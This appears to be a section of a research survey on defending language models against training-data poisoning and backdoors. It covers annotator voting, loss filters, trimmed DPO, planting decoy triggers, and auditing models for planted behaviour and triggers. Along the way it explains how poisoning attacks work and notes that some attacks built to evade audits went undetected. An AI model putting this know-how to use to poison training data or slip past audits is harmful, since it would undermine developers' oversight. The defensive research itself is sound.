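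No published experiment appears to have measured how many poisoned examples an attack on a frontier-size model needs. The closest evidence comes from Bowen and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024 on data with at most 100 poisoned examples. Both models learned to answer questions about Joe Biden with nearly the maximum bias score. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model and has since released more capable ones. The result suggests that scale alone does not make a model resistant, but the experiment fine-tuned finished models for five passes over a small dataset. A frontier developer's own instruction data is likely to be much larger and more varied, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether a few dozen or a few hundred poisoned examples would be enough in that setting.

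## Finding poison, limiting its effect and testing the finished model

If a few dozen poison examples can be enough to plant a behaviour in a model, even in a dataset of almost any size, collecting more clean data gives a developer little protection. The developer can instead check the data before training, train in a way that limits the effect of a few examples, and test the finished model for planted behaviour.

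### Records, votes and separate roles

A record of who supplied each example makes the damage from poisoning easier to repair, although it does not expose the poison. If one example is found to be malicious, the developer can remove everything else from that contributor and retrain. Records also let a developer limit how many tasks each contributor supplies. This would hinder attacks like the one by Wan and colleagues on arbitrary tasks, in which poison confined to two tasks had little effect on others. Limiting the number of examples per contributor would help less, since 50 or 100 examples is a modest contribution to most datasets.

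For preference data, the developer can have three people rank each pair and keep the majority's choice. Suppose 4 of 70 annotators are working together. With one annotator per pair, they control 5.7% of the labels. With three annotators chosen at random, they have a majority on only 0.7% of the pairs, though the developer pays for three times as many judgements.

Voting is much less useful on close pairs, which are the ones RankPoison flips. Suppose honest annotators prefer a brief answer to a digression only 60% of the time. A panel of three honest annotators then picks the digression in 35% of cases, and a panel with one conspirator picks it in 64%. About 16% of panels include at least one conspirator, so the conspirators raise the digression's overall share by 5.0 percentage points, more than the 3.4 points they would add with a single annotator per pair. The digression still wins less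 often with voting (40% of pairs against 43%), because voting also evens out honest disagreement.

In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the same annotator writes the prompt and ranks the answers, so giving these tasks to different people would disrupt it. If the developer sends each prompt to another annotator chosen at random, a prompt with the conspirators' trigger reaches another conspirator about 4% of the time. If honest annotators all agree, the other 96% of labels are correct, and the reward model's margin on those prompts settles at about 3.1 in favor of the correct answer. This does not stop someone who publishes a whole preference dataset and so controls both the prompts and the labels, or an annotator who uses a trigger that already occurs in users' prompts, such as "How".

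Many rankings by the same annotator can provide better evidence of poisoning than any single ranking. If honest annotators choose the longer answer in half of all close pairs, one who ranks 200 such pairs will usually choose it between 86 and 114 times. A conspirator who always chose it would be obvious, but one who chose it 120 times would be hard to accuse, because there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one of 70 honest annotators would reach that number by luck. Real annotators also differ in taste, which makes the comparison harder.

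### Filters that look for surprising examples

Wan and colleagues tested a filter based on the idea that wrongly labeled examples have higher loss. They trained their 3-billion-parameter model for two passes on data with 100 dirty-label poison examples, then calculated its loss on every training example. Removing the 6.3% of the data with the highest loss caught half of the poison. After retraining on the rest, the model misclassified 35.2% of the test inputs with the trigger, compared with 92.8% without the filter. Its ordinary accuracy fell by 3.0%.

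The training set had about 5,000 examples, so the filter removed about 315 to catch 50 poisoned ones. Roughly five out of six of the removed examples were harmless. The result also depended heavily on when the researchers measured the loss.

| Model used to measure the loss | Data removed to catch half of the poison |
| --- | --- |
| Before training on this data | 22.4% |
| After two passes | 6.3% |
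| After six passes | 53.2% |

Before training, many ordinary examples also have a high loss. After six passes, the model has learned the poison, which then has a low loss. The filter is useless at that point, since removing 53.2% of the data at random would catch slightly more than half of the poison. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned cannot easily tell when to apply the filter.

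Wan and colleagues tested the filter only on dirty-label poison, and not against an attacker who expected it. Such an attacker would face a trade-off, because the examples that move the trigger's weight most tend to have a high loss.

Loss filters are weaker against fluent answers because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose an ordinary answer of 100 tokens has a perplexity of 3.9. An attacker replaces two of its tokens with a two-token brand name, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 1 in 3,000. The perplexity rises only to about 4.5, well within the range of clean answers. AutoPoison's brand answers had a similar perplexity, and its refusals were even more predictable than clean answers. A slanted account of a policy may contain no surprising words.

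Filters on users' prompts have the same weakness. ONION, a defence from 2021, uses the small language model GPT-2 to find words that make a prompt less predictable and deletes them before the main model reads it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a backdoor that made it refuse ordinary requests. ONION cut the attack success rate from 87.6% to 45.0% when the trigger was the string "cf". When the trigger was an ordinary sentence about watching a film, it only cut the rate from 86.7% to 85.8%.

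A loss filter could also find some flipped preference pairs. If a reward model trained on honest data gives a pair a large margin, a flipped label has a high loss. At a margin of 0.3, the flipped label's loss is only 0.85, the same as if an honest annotator had preferred the answer with the slightly lower reward. The filter would catch flips on pairs with a large margin and miss those that RankPoison selects. If the reward model has already trained on flipped pairs with a trigger, their loss will also be low.

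### Training for less time

Wan and colleagues noticed that their model learned the ordinary data faster than the poison, so a developer could stop training before the model fully learned the backdoor. They also tried a lower learning rate. The table compares both methods with the filter.

| Defence | Test inputs with the trigger misclassified | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (ten passes) | 92.8% | – |
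| Remove the 6.3% of data with the highest loss, then retrain | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two passes | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Use a tenth of the learning rate | 29.9% | 8.0% |

Stopping training early weakened the attack more than lowering the learning rate did, and it reduced accuracy less. The developer doesn't need to know anything about the poison, but has to accept lower accuracy without knowing whether there is an attack.

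Later work makes early stopping look less promising. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in larger, newer models in a single pass, and their results suggest that an attacker could offset a lower learning rate by contributing more examples.

### Limiting the influence of preference pairs

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues designed a version of DPO to defend against an attacker who flips at most $K$ labels. Earlier robust versions mainly deal with random errors, not deliberate flips.

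The method gives each pair a score, which is the length of the fixed gradient shift that a flip would cause in a log-linear model:

$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x_i,y_i^+) - \psi(x_i,y_i^-)\rVert$$

A flip doesn't change the score, so the developer can calculate the correct scores from data that already contains flips. In the simplest version, Trim-K, the developer removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the remaining set $G$:

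$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trim}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N-K}\sum_{i\in G}\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[h(x_i,y_i^+)-h(x_i,y_i^-)\right]\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs. Trim-K removes the pairs that would do the most damage if flipped, without trying to determine whether they were. A variant, Soft-Trim-K, keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

Yang and colleagues prove that, whichever pairs the attacker flips, the gradient under Trim-K differs from the gradient of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

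$$B + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The term $B$ is the change that trimming would cause even with honest labels, and $\delta$ is the highest score left after trimming. If training stays within a limited region around the reference model, the distance between the trained model and the clean one is also limited.

The guarantee for trimming can be weaker than the one for ordinary DPO. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, $K$ is 50, the removed pairs have an average score of 1.5, and $\delta$ is 1. The surviving flips then contribute at most 0.053, and the paper's general formula limits $B$ to 0.125, for a total of 0.178. Ordinary DPO removes no pairs, so it has no $B$ term, and 50 flips can shift its gradient by at most 50 × 1.5 / 1,000, or 0.075. Trimming therefore gives the better guarantee only if $B$ is below about 0.022, and the developer cannot measure $B$ exactly without the honest labels. Yang and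 colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not rank the methods.

In their main experiments, they flipped 30% of the labels in 160,000 training pairs from SHP, the Reddit collection, which they call a severe stress test. They then measured each trained model's KL divergence from a model trained on clean data, over sets of 100 candidate answers. A lower divergence is better.

| Training method | Flips on the highest-scoring pairs | Flips chosen for a particular target, with an extra penalty on departures from the reference model |
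| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.155 | 0.130 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.064 | 0.123 |
| Trim-K | 0.018 | 0.118 |

The first attack flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes, so the trimmed dataset contained no flips. Trimming reduced the divergence by only 9.3% against the second, a targeted attack from the researchers' earlier paper.

The defence may also work poorly against smaller attacks. On three datasets, trimming combined with the extra penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker had flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than the attack. Successful attacks on language models have mostly poisoned between 0.5% and 5% of the data. The developer must also choose $K$, and the guarantee no longer holds if it is too low, while setting it too high discards good data.

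The guarantee holds for any choice of up to $K$ flips, so it covers an attacker who knows the method. But neither attack in the main experiments was designed to get around trimming, and those experiments used weights on fixed text features, not a model that writes answers. The scores also have no direct connection to triggers, so pairs containing a rare phrase could easily survive trimming.

### Planting harmless backdoors to remove a hidden one

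Kim and Lee's defence, MB-Defense, is for a developer who suspects that the instruction data contains a backdoor but knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The developer first adds their own poison to the data. In the experiments, they used four short strings, such as "mn", as triggers and paired each with a fixed sequence of random words. Examples containing each string replaced 1% of the training data. This is meant to make the model represent the attacker's trigger and the developer's triggers similarly, so that training it to ignore the known triggers also makes it ignore the unknown one.

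In the second stage, the developer takes 128 examples that someone has checked by hand and adds the known triggers to them. If $x$ is the original prompt, $y$ its correct answer, $x_d$ the prompt with a trigger and $y_d$ the sequence of random words, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi(y\mid x) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d\mid x_d)}\right)\right]$$

The first part preserves ordinary behaviour. The second, weighted by $\lambda = 0.1$, rewards the correct answer over the random words when a trigger is present.

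The researchers tested four kinds of trigger and two behaviours, rudeness and refusal, on four models. The next table gives the attack success rates for refusal on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For comparison, it includes ordinary training on the same 128 clean examples and a method that replaces half of the model's weights with those of a clean model before that training.

| Trigger | No defence | Clean training | Half of the weights replaced | MB-Defense |
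| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The string "cf" | 87.6% | 87.6% | 69.3% | 1.8% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 87.2% | 86.9% | 82.1% | 1.8% |
| A fixed sentence | 86.7% | 85.8% | 83.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 87.0% | 50.5% | 27.5% | 2.3% |

There is some direct evidence that the triggers merged. After the first stage, the attacker's trigger and the developer's triggers changed the model's internal state in overlapping directions. The developer's triggers also sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour, although the training data had paired them only with random words.

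The paper reports that MB-Defense restored up to 98% of a clean model's performance. A clean 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed 90.4% of instructions correctly. After an attack and MB-Defense, the figure ranged from 76.6% to 88.9%.

The method was also sensitive to the number of planted triggers. When a smaller Qwen3 was tested with rudeness as the target behaviour, planting two or four triggers kept the attack success rate below 2% for every kind of attack. Planting one failed against attacks that used unusual sentence structure, which succeeded 99.1% of the time. With six, the rates ranged from 38.5% to 97.2%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many triggers teach the model to respond to anything odd in the prompt. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger could not measure these rates and would have to assume that four was the right number.

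The attacks in these experiments poisoned 20% of the training data, or about 10,000 examples. A backdoor planted with 50 examples might be easier to remove because it is weaker, or it might fail to merge with the developer's triggers. Kim and Lee also leave open what happens with several attackers, and their main results do not include an attacker who anticipates the defence. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes another method that relies on mechanisms shared between a backdoor the developer plants and an unknown one.

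### Rewards that a program checks

Another way to prevent false rankings is to train without rankings. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. On a mathematics problem, a program can score answers 1 if they match the known solution and 0 if they don't. If two of eight answers match, training makes those two more likely. Sanderson and colleagues argue that this leaves no preference labels for an outsider to falsify, though they did not test this.

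The protection comes from the checked reward, not from GRPO itself. If developers run GRPO with a reward model trained on human rankings, false rankings matter again. Checked rewards work only where a program can recognise a good result, which rules out qualities that still require judgement, such as whether an answer is tactful or balanced.

Several entry points remain. An outsider may supply the problems, the solutions or the tests for code. A false solution in the answer key rewards wrong answers much as a label flip does, but only when the model gives that same false solution. Instruction tuning usually comes first and can plant a backdoor that the checks do not test for. For example, a correct chemistry answer that also recommends the attacker's textbook would earn full reward. Sanderson and colleagues also cite Blagoev and colleagues, who showed that GRPO can be poisoned when untrusted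 computers generate the answers used in training.

### Auditing a model for planted content

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually cannot inspect its training data, so they have to test the model itself. Malware scanners can find harmful code in a model file, but finding a backdoor takes a different kind of test because a backdoor is behaviour stored in the weights, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

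*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents an audit for the attacks in PoisonForge, a benchmark that Sun also led. In these attacks, the task itself is the trigger. The auditor needs query access to both the suspect model and the base model it was fine-tuned from, as well as a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one, but doesn't need the training data or the planted text.

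The audit has two stages. The first looks for tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. The base model writes up to 64 tokens in answer to each test prompt, and at every position the auditor compares the probabilities that the two models give to the next token. If these distributions are $p$ and $q$, the measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

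The score is 0 when the models agree exactly and 0.69 when they have no possible token in common. The auditor averages it within each of 141 tasks and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the probabilities, so a high score does not prove poisoning.

In the second stage, both models write 90 answers for each of the three tasks. The auditor searches for strings of up to six words that recur in the suspect model's answers and never appear in the base model's. If such a string appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers, the auditor reports poison.

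Sun and colleagues trained 216 poisoned models with 10, 30 or 50 poison examples added to 1,000 clean ones. They counted an attack as successful if the planted text appeared in at least 60% of answers.

| Result | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned models | 108 | 108 |
| Poisoned task among the top three | 73 | 81 |
| Planted text detected if the auditor already knows the task | 64 | 68 |
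| Full audit reports the right task | 56 | 61 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

On Llama, the full audit found 45 of the 53 successful attacks but only 11 of the 55 weaker ones, largely because detection and success use the same threshold. An attack that put an advertiser's brand in half of all answers would probably satisfy the advertiser, but it would count as a failure here, and the audit would often miss it.

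The audit wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models and one or two of another 48. If poisoning is rare, even these error rates would make most alarms false. For example, if one in 1,000 published models were poisoned, an auditor who caught 85% of poisoned models and wrongly flagged 3.3% of clean ones would raise about 40 false alarms for every poisoned model found. However, the audit also returns the suspicious words, such as "make sure" in one clean model, so an auditor could quickly dismiss most of the false alarms.

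Testing does not change the model, so it does not affect ordinary performance. Generating one model's 90 answers takes about 2.3 minutes per task on a powerful graphics processor. Testing all 141 tasks instead of three took about 31 times as long and worked much worse, because 21 of the 30 clean models then had at least one recurring phrase that looked suspicious.

Three changes to the test on Llama show how much the audit depends on its assumptions.

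| Change | Correct reports before | Correct reports after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The auditor's instructions use different wording from the poison's | 55 of 108 | 34 of 108 |
| The clean training data covers 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20 | 8 of 12 | At most 2 of 12 |
| The auditor's list lacks the poisoned task | 56 of 108 | 0 of 108 |

The first drop occurred partly because the new wording also weakened the attacks. Testing ten tasks instead of three reversed the second drop, but took about three times as much computation and might raise more false alarms. In the third case, eight models still triggered an alarm about some other task.

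Access to the models' internal states did not help an auditor who lacked clean models fine-tuned on the same task. Comparing those states placed the poisoned task in the top three for at most 29 of the 108 Llama models. The first stage did work on a different kind of attack, Virtual Prompt Injection, ranking the target topic first for six of seven poisoned models.

Sun and colleagues also tested attacks designed to evade the audit. Trying to avoid detection made most of these attacks weaker, but one design still worked and went undetected.

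### Reconstructing a trigger

When the trigger is a phrase, an auditor can try to recover it from the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner based on the finding that models with backdoors tend to memorise their poison examples. The scanner samples text from the model, collects recurring strings, and tests how the model responds to each one. When a prompt contains the trigger, the model's attention focuses unusually on the trigger in isolation, and its output becomes much less random (The Hacker News, 2026). The auditor needs access to the model's internal attention patterns, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour.

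According to AI News, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and reconstructed working triggers for most of the models backdoored to write vulnerable code. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

Sun and colleagues tested the scanner independently. It flagged two of four models with an explicit trigger, and on one of these, a publicly released model, the trigger appeared in 288 of 510 samples. It flagged none of 18 models in which the task was the trigger, and these models scored no higher than clean ones. Samples from all 18 contained fragments of the planted text, so the models had memorised some poison, but there was no trigger phrase for the scanner to reconstruct.

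Triggers based on meaning are also difficult to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step of the scanner on a model whose trigger was a prompt obsessed with Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it. A model can easily memorise a fixed phrase because it is identical in every poison example, but an obsessive tone takes a different form each time.

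Defenders who know the planted behaviour may still be unable to identify its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to a model's internal state that would make it perform a known action, then tried to infer the trigger's meaning from those changes. This worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed on more realistic models.

Recovering a trigger is also only a first step towards repairing the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could set off the same backdoor. This makes detection easier, since an approximate trigger may be enough, but blocking one phrase is not a reliable fix. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger, using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into simpler features.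 Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it.

### How far to trust a detection rate

A detector's score depends on the poisoned models used to test it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found that existing detectors did well on standard benchmarks but much worse when the backdoor came from training more or less intensive than the benchmark's default. A high score can therefore mean only that a detector recognises one way of planting backdoors. An attacker who only supplies data doesn't choose how intensively the developer trains, so a detector can miss a backdoor even if the attacker didn't try to evade detection.

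Li and colleagues divided fine-tuning into three phases, before, during and after the weights change, and tested defences from one phase against attacks from another. The defences rarely worked outside their own phase, and their success depended on the type of model and whether it had already had safety training. A developer who uses one defence in each phase would still need to test them together on their own model.
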